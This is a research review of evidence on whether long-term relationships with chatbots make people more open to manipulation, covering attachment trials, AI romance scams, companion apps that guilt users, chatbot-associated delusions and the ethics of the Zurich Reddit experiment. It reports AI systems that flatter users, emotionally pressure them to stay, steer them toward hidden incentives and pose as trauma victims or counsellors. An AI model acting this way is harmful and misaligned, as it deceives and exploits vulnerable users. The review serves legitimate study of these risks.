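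In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed whether the model remembered them (83.6 points compared with 33.0), but its memory had little effect on most measures of attachment.

Since people can exaggerate their feelings in a survey, the researchers added a test of behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. This fits the idea that attachment takes time, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. On average, relationship-seeking models didn't clearly draw more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because the coldest model drew surprisingly many.

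Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, they estimate that one more would show the pattern. They classified people only by whether each of the two trends went up or down, so even very slight changes were enough to count.

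### Did attachment change what people believed or did?

The published results contain two hints that a relationship with a chatbot may make people easier to influence. The first is the reliance measure, which included a question about whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. But the researchers combined it with a question about wanting to talk to the AI between sessions, and the overall difference was only 2.7 points. People may also have acted on advice they would have taken from anyone. The second hint is the larger effect of emotional topics, but this could mean only that a conversation about sleep or a difficult boss produces more usable advice than one about government policy.

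The other hint is that after a month, people with relationship-seeking models believed more strongly that AI is conscious and has feelings, by 4.9 points. After a single session the difference was 0.9 points, which chance could explain. The result is striking because nobody had set out to argue for this belief. However, the relationship-seeking model talked as if it had emotions and a life of its own, so people heard a sort of evidence for AI consciousness every weekday for four weeks. That repetition alone could have changed their belief, without the friendship making them easier to influence.

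Friendliness might even make a chatbot less persuasive. The steering vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In tests of the model, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced. A companion that nearly always agrees with people is unlikely to talk them out of their opinions. A developer could presumably train a model to be warm and still argue, but these results can't show how well that would work.

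### People in love with chatbots

Experiments with volunteers may miss the most intense relationships. *People are falling in love with AI*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes a study led by Spain's INGENIO institute in which researchers interviewed 17 people in romantic relationships with chatbots. Almost none had been looking for romance. One started by asking ChatGPT about a legal case and another by asking about workouts, and the conversations gradually became more personal. One participant held a marriage ceremony, and another asked her AI for permission before agreeing to the interview.

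Several participants said they trusted their AI partner more than they trusted people, because it wouldn't gossip or use their secrets against them. They shared medical conditions, financial details and traumatic memories. One woman hesitated to send a photograph, but sent it after the AI assured her it would stay private. Another participant linked a digital wallet so that the AI could choose and buy gifts.

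These accounts show how much access and authority some people give a chatbot, but they can't show what caused it. The researchers interviewed people because they were in such relationships, so the study has no comparison group and leaves out those who tried a companion app and lost interest. The woman with the photograph might have sent it even to a chatbot she had just started using. The interviews are still a more useful guide than another survey of casual users to the people an experiment would need to recruit.

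### A week of texting, then a request

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone online before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners tried to build a platonic friendship, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

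Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall trust score). The differences were clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but less certain for reliability. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI, and 46% followed its request, compared with 18% for the human partner.

With 22 people, those percentages mean that about 10 installed the AI's app and about 4 installed the human's. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of the result depends on how many people followed one request but not the other. If all 4 who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference. Another 10 people enrolled but withdrew, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study.

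The human partners suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some people may just have wanted the productivity app more. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. They may have been less attentive than an AI, which doesn't tire, and perhaps less persuasive than a professional scammer.

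A more basic limit is that everyone had a week of friendly contact before the request. Because nobody received the request from a stranger, the study can't show whether that contact increased compliance a great deal or hardly at all. The AI received higher trust scores and more compliance, which fits the idea that trust makes people comply, but something else about the AI could have raised both.

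People's belief that they were texting with a human probably mattered too. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, which used a procedure designed to help strangers become close quickly. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. The results of the scam study may therefore apply to an AI that impersonates a person, but much less to a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI.

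Scammers seem convinced that building relationships with victims works. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that, in one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, and the rest included the specialists who took the money. Criminals would probably not pay staff to do this if it earned nothing. But the insiders also described dropping unpromising targets early, so those who stay until the request for money are a selected group. Weeks of contact may make people more trusting, but a scam could also profit if the contact mainly reveals who was already trusting, which would not mean that a relationship makes people easier to influence.

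### When a companion doesn't want to say goodbye

Companion apps can influence their users without first building much of a relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging only four messages with the app's chatbot before saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

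To test the messages, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. When it claimed to need them, they stayed for 42 seconds. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times as much engagement, sounds less dramatic when expressed in seconds, and many of the people who replied were repeating that they wanted to leave.

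The hint worked mainly through curiosity, according to the researchers' statistical analysis. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. That makes sense, since few people would feel responsible for a companion's happiness after knowing it for 15 minutes.

In Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation beforehand changed the hint's effect. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes and then receive either the neutral reply or the hint. The hint kept people talking in both groups, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference to the extra time, messages or words. If responses varied about as much as in the previous experiment, the margin of error on the difference in extra time would be roughly 18 seconds either way, compared with a total effect of around 80 seconds. Tripling the length of the chat therefore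 can't have strengthened the tactic by much.

This is the only randomised test here of whether more prior contact strengthens manipulation, and it found no effect. But it compared two lengths of a first meeting, and it used the tactic that depends least on a relationship, since anyone might want to know what the "one more thing" is. An appeal to guilt should depend much more on whether someone cares about the companion, and De Freitas and colleagues accept that a longer or more intimate relationship could strengthen such appeals.

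Manipulation can also damage a relationship. In a fourth study, 1,137 people read an imaginary exchange with a companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the companion claimed to need the user and 74 when it tried to hold them back physically. After the hint, the average was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye, even though people saw the hint as more manipulative. A company that wanted to keep its users would presumably choose the hint. These participants had no bond with the app, and people who already love their companion might be more forgiving of the other messages.

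### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor Kalla's eight-week stealth experiment randomly varied the strength of a long relationship and then reported how far people moved towards a chosen belief or an act that required some sacrifice.

Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this in other ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) randomly varied a chatbot's warmth and whether it related its explanations to the user's background, then recorded whether people accepted a recommended budget for a fictional city facing floods. But participants had only just met the chatbot, so the study measures the effect of a friendly manner rather than an established relationship. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of closeness people felt to a chatbot was associated with a €1.00 larger donation. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign closeness, so the association may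 arise because generous people feel closer to everyone.

| Study | What the researchers varied at random | Trust or attachment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Measured over 4 weeks | Not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | How much the AI sought a relationship, topic, memory | Measured over 4 weeks | Only hints in the published results |
| Gressel and colleagues | Nothing about the relationship's length or closeness | Measured after 1 week | One small request |
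| De Freitas and colleagues, Study 3 | 5 or 15 minutes of earlier chat, and the goodbye reply | Not measured | Extra time in the chat |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Warmth and personal references | First meeting only | Accepting a recommended budget |

Research on human persuasion only partly fills the gap. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found surprisingly little direct experimental evidence that liking someone makes people comply with their requests, though people obviously do favours for friends. It also cites a 1997 study in which the effect of receiving a favour was much weaker after a week.

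The missing data may already exist. Kirk and colleagues included weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, or discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left the results for a separate manuscript. Because the warmth of each participant's AI was randomly assigned, those results could show whether warmer models were more persuasive, and whether their advantage grew between the first week and the fourth. An advantage in the first week would suggest that a friendly manner is enough to make a model more persuasive. Growth in that advantage would be better evidence that the relationship itself has an effect, although people's changing reactions to the model's style could also contribute.

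A cleaner test would have one group use a friendly chatbot for a month and another group use a businesslike one. People in both groups would then hear the same argument in the same friendly style, either from the chatbot they had been using or from a new one. If the familiar chatbot was more persuasive than the new one in the friendly group but not in the businesslike group, attachment would be the most likely explanation.

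Researchers would need to measure both opinions and actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that learning something from the conversation was associated with changes in attitude but not in behaviour. Attachment to a companion chatbot could easily change behaviour without changing attitudes, if people did what it asked as a favour but were not convinced by its reasons.

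The experiment would also have to be large, which adds to the ethical difficulty. Suppose the relationship raised the effect of an argument from 10 points to 13, on a scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30. An 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference would require about 1,570 people in each of the two groups compared, if the analysis didn't adjust for their starting opinions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 800 people had a relationship-seeking model and about 800 had a relationship-avoiding one. By the same calculation, a comparison of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points but could easily miss one of 3.

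## Is sustained influence the likelier route to serious harm?

Sustained influence is probably the likelier route to some serious harms, but not to serious harm in general. Fraud is the clearest example, because criminals take large sums both from people they have courted online for months and from people they have just phoned. The usual argument for the slow route has four premises:

1. Serious harm requires someone to do something costly or out of character, such as handing over their savings.
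2. People seldom do such things after one conversation with a stranger.
3. Manipulators who succeed usually need time, trust and a victim who is cut off from other advice.
4. Chatbots can supply time and trust cheaply.

If all four are true, researchers who test ten-minute conversations will miss most of the danger.

### Does serious harm need a costly act?

Some serious harms don't require the people being influenced to give up much. A voter gives up almost nothing by changing their vote, yet enough changed votes can decide an election. The analysts who followed their AI agent's hidden preference also gave up nothing by agreeing with it.

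A harmful act also doesn't have to feel out of character. Suppose a caller claims to be from the bank and says thieves are emptying the customer's account. A customer who moves their savings to a "safe account" thinks they are being careful. The scammer has changed what the customer believes is happening, not what they value, and that can take minutes. The premise fits better when people must knowingly accept something they would normally refuse, such as cutting off their family or helping with a crime.

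### What a single call can achieve

AI experiments provide almost no evidence on whether one conversation can lead to a costly act. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people had only £1 to give. Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that success in persuading people to give fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations.

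Crime figures are more informative. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* reports that some of the costliest scams began with a fake security alert. The scammers then persuaded victims to move money to "protect" it. The table gives British figures for 2023, from Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, and for 2025, from UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body. The last column is losses divided by cases.

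| Type of fraud | Losses | Cases | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, 2023 | £36.5m | 4,160 | £8,800 |
| Bank or police impersonation, 2023 | £78.9m | 10,594 | £7,400 |
| Purchase, 2023 | £85.9m | 156,516 | £550 |
| Investment, 2025 | £221.5m | 14,893 | £14,900 |

Romance scammers took only about 18% more per case than people posing as the bank or the police, and the impersonators took more than twice as much in total. Some impersonators may have called back over several days, so this isn't strictly a comparison of one conversation with many. Even so, large losses don't seem to require a long relationship.

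Most scam attempts fail. Quartz (2026) reports that about a million Americans complained of imposter scams in 2025, and roughly four in five of them had lost nothing. Many others probably hung up and never reported the call. The premise that people seldom comply with a stranger is therefore true of the average call, but a scammer who can make thousands of calls doesn't need a high success rate, and automated callers could make far more calls than that.

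### What months of trust add

Romance scammers spend much more time on each victim. They sometimes wait months before showing their intentions, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a common sequence in which the scammer builds a relationship, turns the conversation to money, and offers to help the victim invest.

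The typical American victim loses more to a romance scam than to an imposter scam. According to FTC data reported in Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*, the median loss to a romance scam was $2,218 in the third quarter of 2025. The median for imposter scams over the whole year was $700. The two categories may overlap, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

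Even a real gap wouldn't show that affection made people easier to persuade. Victims of a long scam have more chances to pay, so their total losses can grow even if no single payment becomes more likely. A long scam also gives scammers time to drop people who show doubts, as the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described.

Losses to investment scams, the largest category, also don't show whether sustained influence is the likelier route to serious harm, because the totals combine some scams that follow months of courtship with others that start with an advertisement. Investment scams caused about half of all reported US fraud losses in 2025, according to an FTC official quoted in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. In Australia, they accounted for A$172.2 million of the A$334.9 million in reported scam losses, according to the National Anti-Scam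 Centre. Reported losses there were slightly higher for phishing, in which a fake message tricks people into revealing passwords or bank details, than for romance scams (A$31.1 million and A$28.7 million).

Coercive groups fit the premise about time better. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics familiar from cults, such as flooding a recruit with praise and then withdrawing it, making ever larger demands, and encouraging the recruit to leave old friends behind. These tactics take time, because withdrawing praise has little force until the recruit depends on it. But members' histories are a biased guide to how well the tactics work, since they leave out everyone who went to one meeting and never returned. Compliance also may not require full belief. Research summarised in cmarmitage's *Preach To More Than the Choir* suggests that behaviour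 changes more easily than belief among people leaving extremist groups.

A caller can isolate someone without months of contact, by keeping them on the line for an hour and warning them that the bank's own staff are under suspicion.

### What chatbots can supply

A chatbot can spend long periods talking with someone at almost no cost. This matters most for romance fraud, since most of the staff in the operation Gressel and colleagues described did this kind of work. It is less certain that a chatbot can gain people's trust, because the experiments on attachment found modest effects that didn't always grow.

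Conversations with chatbots are also private. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that journalists and watchdogs can expose a misleading political advertisement but never see what a chatbot tells one user. Friends and relatives don't see it either, so nobody is there to object. However, a first conversation is just as private as a later one, so privacy alone doesn't make sustained influence the likelier route to serious harm.

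People may also resist a chatbot less from the start. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued against participants' views on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking with a person. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they saw little point in arguing. If this also happens on more serious subjects, an AI might need less time than a human manipulator.

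People could come to rely on a chatbot without feeling affection for it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" to mean letting an AI system take over the work of forming and maintaining one's beliefs. Someone who asked a chatbot what to think about every new issue would give it many chances to influence them. This influence would be cumulative, but it would not be the relational kind described in the premise about trust.

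### Delusions after long chatbot use

Clinicians have begun to describe people who developed or strengthened delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Morrin and colleagues, a team mostly at King's College London, call these AI-associated delusions. Many are about the chatbot itself. Other common themes include living in a simulation, having a special mission, and being in a romance with the AI. In the cases reported so far, patients have rarely had the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. Some needed emergency assessment. Others were harmed mainly by compulsive use, neglecting food, sleep and relationships to work on a grand project with the AI.

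Morrin and colleagues suggest that these cases are the extreme end of a more common process they call epistemic drift, a gradual change in what feels true or plausible. They treat a chatbot's statements as testimony and use "precision" to mean the weight a person gives that testimony relative to what they already believe. They say memory, warmth and frequent agreement can all increase that weight.

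An invented example shows how this could work. Someone rates an idea at 20 out of 100 and gives this opinion a weight of 9. A chatbot fully endorses the idea, which counts as a rating of 100, and the person gives its statement a weight of 1. The new rating is the weighted average:

(9 × 20 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10 = 28

If a warmer chatbot's statement gets a weight of 3, the rating rises to 40 instead. Even at a weight of 1, nine endorsements would raise it to 60, and 27 to 80. The user is treating each endorsement as if it came from a separate, informed source, but a chatbot that keeps repeating the user's own idea provides no new evidence.

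Drift is still a hypothesis, and it may not take months. Morrin and colleagues leave open whether the effects are strongest within one interaction or over extended use. They cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and certain. Participants tended to see that chatbot as unbiased.

### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

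Heavier chatbot use often seems to come before stronger conviction. This is consistent with the chatbot driving the conviction, but heavier use could also be an early sign of an illness that had already begun. Someone whose world was starting to feel strange or threatening might turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Many patients also had other risk factors, such as earlier signs of psychosis, unstable moods, isolation or insomnia. In some early cases, people were taking stimulants or drugs for Parkinson's disease that act on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in how important things feel.

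Morrin and colleagues conclude that in most cases the chatbot triggers, prolongs or provides the setting for the change in belief, but should not be treated as its only cause. They recommend recording what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot. A short break may weaken the conviction in some people, which would suggest that the conversations were sustaining it. In others the delusion persists, which fits an underlying vulnerability better, though the conversations could still have triggered it.

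Case reports also can't show how common the problem is. Morrin and colleagues presume that such delusions are infrequent, but they note that nobody has done the population studies needed to check. A rise in cases could just mean that more people with psychosis now use chatbots and incorporate them into their delusions, as they once did with radio or television.

### Drifting into agreement and pursuing a goal

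A chatbot doesn't need a goal to contribute to a delusion. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly even when they aren't accurate. When a user proposes an idea and the chatbot agrees and elaborates, the user can gradually come to hold a belief that nobody chose in advance. This can do severe harm, but it isn't evidence that an AI could lead the same person to a belief or action chosen by someone else.

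An AI can also have tendencies that nobody intended. Morrin and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which two copies of a Claude model talked freely to each other. In 90–100% of the conversations, they shifted to spiritual or meditative themes within about 30 turns. If something similar happened with a human user, the conversation might drift towards the model's habits as well as the user's ideas.

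*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a model steers people who want practical or personal advice towards a hidden incentive. A chatbot with a hidden goal can't simply agree with everything, because it has to change what someone believes or does. It could, however, agree about most things and push only on the one decision that matters to its goal. The delusion cases show that people may come to trust an agreeable chatbot a great deal, but not that they would keep trusting it once it started to push.

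Drift and steering also call for different tests. Researchers could look for drift by checking whether a chatbot reinforces whatever a user brings to it. To detect steering, they would need to check whether users with different starting views end up closer to the same target.

### The sceptics' case

Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part. A persuader must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and then change a view they already hold, which he considers harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but low costs don't remove these obstacles.

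Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments and finds almost none. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every thousand contacted. Covert foreign campaigns did little better. When OpenAI first reported on five operations that had used its models, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

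He thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have agreed to give the AI their attention and may not hold their views very strongly. The eight-week experiment, in which hidden arguments had almost no effect, also supports the sceptics.

The reply rate is Tadepalli's best evidence, because it directly measures the obstacle that he and Simon describe. The advertising figures are much weaker evidence, because an AI-generated video is an advertisement rather than a conversation, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that many of the videos showed scenes too absurd to believe. Tadepalli also argues that successful AI messaging should have helped Republicans beat their polls, whereas polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But polls would already include anyone persuaded before the pollsters called, and an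 error of four points could easily hide a small effect in Republicans' favor.

### What elections and averages leave out

Both sceptics accept that people can be persuaded once they are listening, and some evidence for this comes from outside paid experiments. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so the study supports the sceptics' view that attention is the main obstacle. But people who use a chatbot every day already give it their attention.

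Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social-media persuasion. Elections and public debates would be poor evidence of harm to a few people in private. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, about 11,200 Americans reported losing money to romance scams, or roughly one adult in 24,000. An experiment with 3,000 randomly chosen adults over those three months would probably have included none of them. Yet they lost $398 million in total, or about $35,500 each on average. That average is 16 times the median, so a small number of victims must have lost very large sums.

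The same reasoning applies to crimes that an AI might encourage. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that even a low rate of successful persuasion can do serious harm when the topic is a severe crime, and that tests may leave out the vulnerable people most at risk. These are good reasons not to infer safety from a small average effect, but they don't show that vulnerable people are being harmed.

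Some researchers also expect slow damage to society as a whole. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, says the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. He may be right, but this only explains how the damage could exist without affecting election results. To find out whether it exists, researchers would need to measure trust over several years and separate the effect of AI from other causes of decline.

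### Which route fits which harm?

The case that serious harm requires a long relationship is weakest for mass voting. Monbiot (2026), in *Hear This*, quotes Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's conclusion that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections is zero. He describes deep canvassing as the exception. Volunteers spend 10 to 20 minutes listening to a voter and sharing their own experiences, and the effects appear to last for months, although the voter and the canvasser may never meet again. A chatbot could replace much of the volunteers' labour, but it would have no experiences of its own to share, and voters would still have to answer it. A slight slant in a popular assistant's answers to people who ask how to vote is a more plausible route. It would require wide use but no close relationship.

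Criminals already defraud individuals through both brief and sustained contact, but AI may change sustained fraud more. They could always send thousands of fake bank alerts cheaply, but until recently each online romance needed a person to write the messages. In Britain, losses to romance fraud rose by 23% in 2025 and losses to investment fraud by 40%, while losses to impersonators who tell victims to move money to a "safe account" fell by 12%. UK Finance credits prevention and public awareness for that fall. It's easier to warn customers about a familiar phone script than about someone they love. A notice from Wrotham Parish Council (2026) says that investigators are seeing more AI-generated images and messages in romance fraud, but that doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

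For people in key positions, the most likely route to serious harm may be through the work they delegate. A quick deception can also exploit delegation, as in CEO fraud, where a criminal poses as a company's boss and orders an employee to make an urgent payment. But an organisation can require a second person to approve large payments, and British losses to this fraud fell to a record low in 2025. Slanted advice is harder to catch because each piece of it can be defensible. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that an AI could also influence someone through their allies, their constituents and the information they see. A minister who never used a chatbot could still read briefings that staff had prepared with one. The analysts' experiment makes this kind of influence plausible for close technical decisions, but nobody has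 tested it on decisions that senior officials care about, or over several months, when they might notice a pattern.

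## Why are long manipulation experiments so rarely run?

A realistic test of long-term manipulation would require researchers to manipulate people for weeks without their full consent. Ethics committees have good reason to resist that, and the study would also be expensive and easy to spoil. Kalla ran eight weeks of hidden argument about an economic policy, so length alone isn't the obstacle. A chatbot that wins people's trust and then uses it against their interests is much harder to justify.

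### Consent, deception and debriefing

People have a right to know what a study will do to them, but anyone who reads "this chatbot will gain your trust and then mislead you" on a consent form will be on guard for two months. Researchers who want to test hidden manipulation therefore have to hide at least part of it from participants.

Many researchers compromise by disclosing part of the plan. Shen and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter mildly persuasive language, told them that the consent form left out some details, and revealed the AI's hidden incentive afterwards. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that the chatbot would mimic human behaviour, but learned about its conversational strategies only in stages during a later interview. They could then withdraw their data.

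Honestly warning participants may weaken an AI's influence less than researchers fear. In *Just the facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points even when the researchers had told people that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. But that chatbot relied on evidence, which people can still find convincing when they know why they are hearing it. A warning would probably weaken the effect of pretended affection more.

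Ethics committees can sometimes waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions in US rules. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants the missing information afterwards. The minimal-risk condition rules out most tests of serious manipulation, because an experiment can meet it only if the manipulation targets something that hardly matters.

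Debriefing protects people well in a short study, such as the experiments in which chatbots promoted conspiracy theories and participants received a correction immediately afterward. In an eight-week study, debriefing people early would end the experiment, so someone misled by the chatbot in week two could stop taking a medicine in week three, and a debriefing in week eight couldn't undo that.

Some safeguards protect society better than they protect participants. According to AIhub, the researchers in the election experiments described earlier randomised which candidate the chatbot supported so that the study wouldn't shift opinion overall. A participant could still have cast a vote they later regretted.

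Participants' relationships with a chatbot add another difficulty because ending them can hurt, as the sadness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. A participant who quits such a study also loses the chatbot companion, so withdrawing becomes harder as attachment grows. Debriefing could also be cruel to a lonely person, who would learn that the chatbot's affection was part of the experiment.

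### Leaving out the people most at risk

Sen and colleagues compare this kind of research with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Under the medical guidelines, researchers should use the lowest dose that works, screen volunteers' health, and monitor them closely during and after the study. They should also not select people for their vulnerability or inability to refuse. A manipulation study that followed similar guidelines would exclude anyone with recent psychosis or severe depression, and perhaps anyone who was very lonely.

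Those may be the people whom a manipulative chatbot would harm most. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable in this way, and that eight weeks with the chatbot would seriously harm one in a hundred of them and nobody else. The chatbot would then seriously harm 500 out of a million users. A trial that screened out the vulnerable 5% would find no serious harm, however many participants it had.

### The secret accounts on r/changemyview

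The best-known attempt to avoid the consent problem is the University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Its undisclosed AI accounts were much more persuasive than most human users. To personalize some replies, the researchers used a separate AI model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces that model's instructions, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

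The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March, after the experiment had ended. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' public post, which quotes the researchers' message. In it, they argued that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told users on 26 April, about five months after some of them had replied to these accounts in November.

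Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory, asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with humans, and whether the forum could still serve its purpose if they didn't. SWI swissinfo.ch reported concern that the profiling might have broken data-protection law.

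The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts instead of experimenting on unwitting users. That is a fair criticism of the claim that no other method existed, although researchers can't tell from an archive whether a new argument would have changed the original poster's mind.

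In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would accept a study without consent if the risk were no greater than in daily life, no other scientific method could answer the question, and the knowledge were worth the intrusion. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them remove their data. For the Reddit study, she would also have required the moderators' permission. She says that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits that she might not have foreseen it as a reviewer.

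Before the study, the university's ethics committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the principal investigator received a formal warning, but the university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

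Still, the study provides little evidence about influence over time. The accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so they almost always commented only once in each. Although the experiment ran for four months, the typical user was involved for perhaps a few minutes. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study didn't control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the AI's apparent successes may have involved persuading other AI accounts.

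Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the comments, which the moderators had released. They used a language model to classify the tactics and found claims of personal experience in 65% of the comments. An AI has no such experience, so the false life stories that caused the outrage were routine. About 43% of comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnic group, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. Appeals to confirmation bias, which the abstract also stresses, appear in only 24% of comments in the detailed results.

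The analysis can't show which tactics worked, because Jaidka and Ahmed didn't measure persuasion and couldn't tell which model or experimental condition had produced each comment. It is more useful as a warning to ethics committees. In Zurich, the models wrote each reply after the committee had finished its review, so the committee couldn't read the replies in advance as it could have read a fixed script. The Zurich researchers checked every comment but evidently let the invented experiences through.

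### How many people would it take?

Repeated influence may have small average effects, and these require very large samples. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

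where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For Kalla's estimate of 0.034 SD, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.001156, or about 13,600 people per group.

Asking for people's opinions at the start reduces this number a lot. If those answers explain 70% of the variation in the later ones, only 30% remains as noise, so the number falls to 0.3 × 13,600, or about 4,100.

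| Effect to detect | People per group, final answers only | People per group, earlier answers explain 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 36 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 470 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of hidden argument) | 13,600 | 4,100 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A study also has to recruit more people than the table shows, because some will drop out. If 20% did, researchers would have to start with about 5,100 people per group to finish with 4,100.

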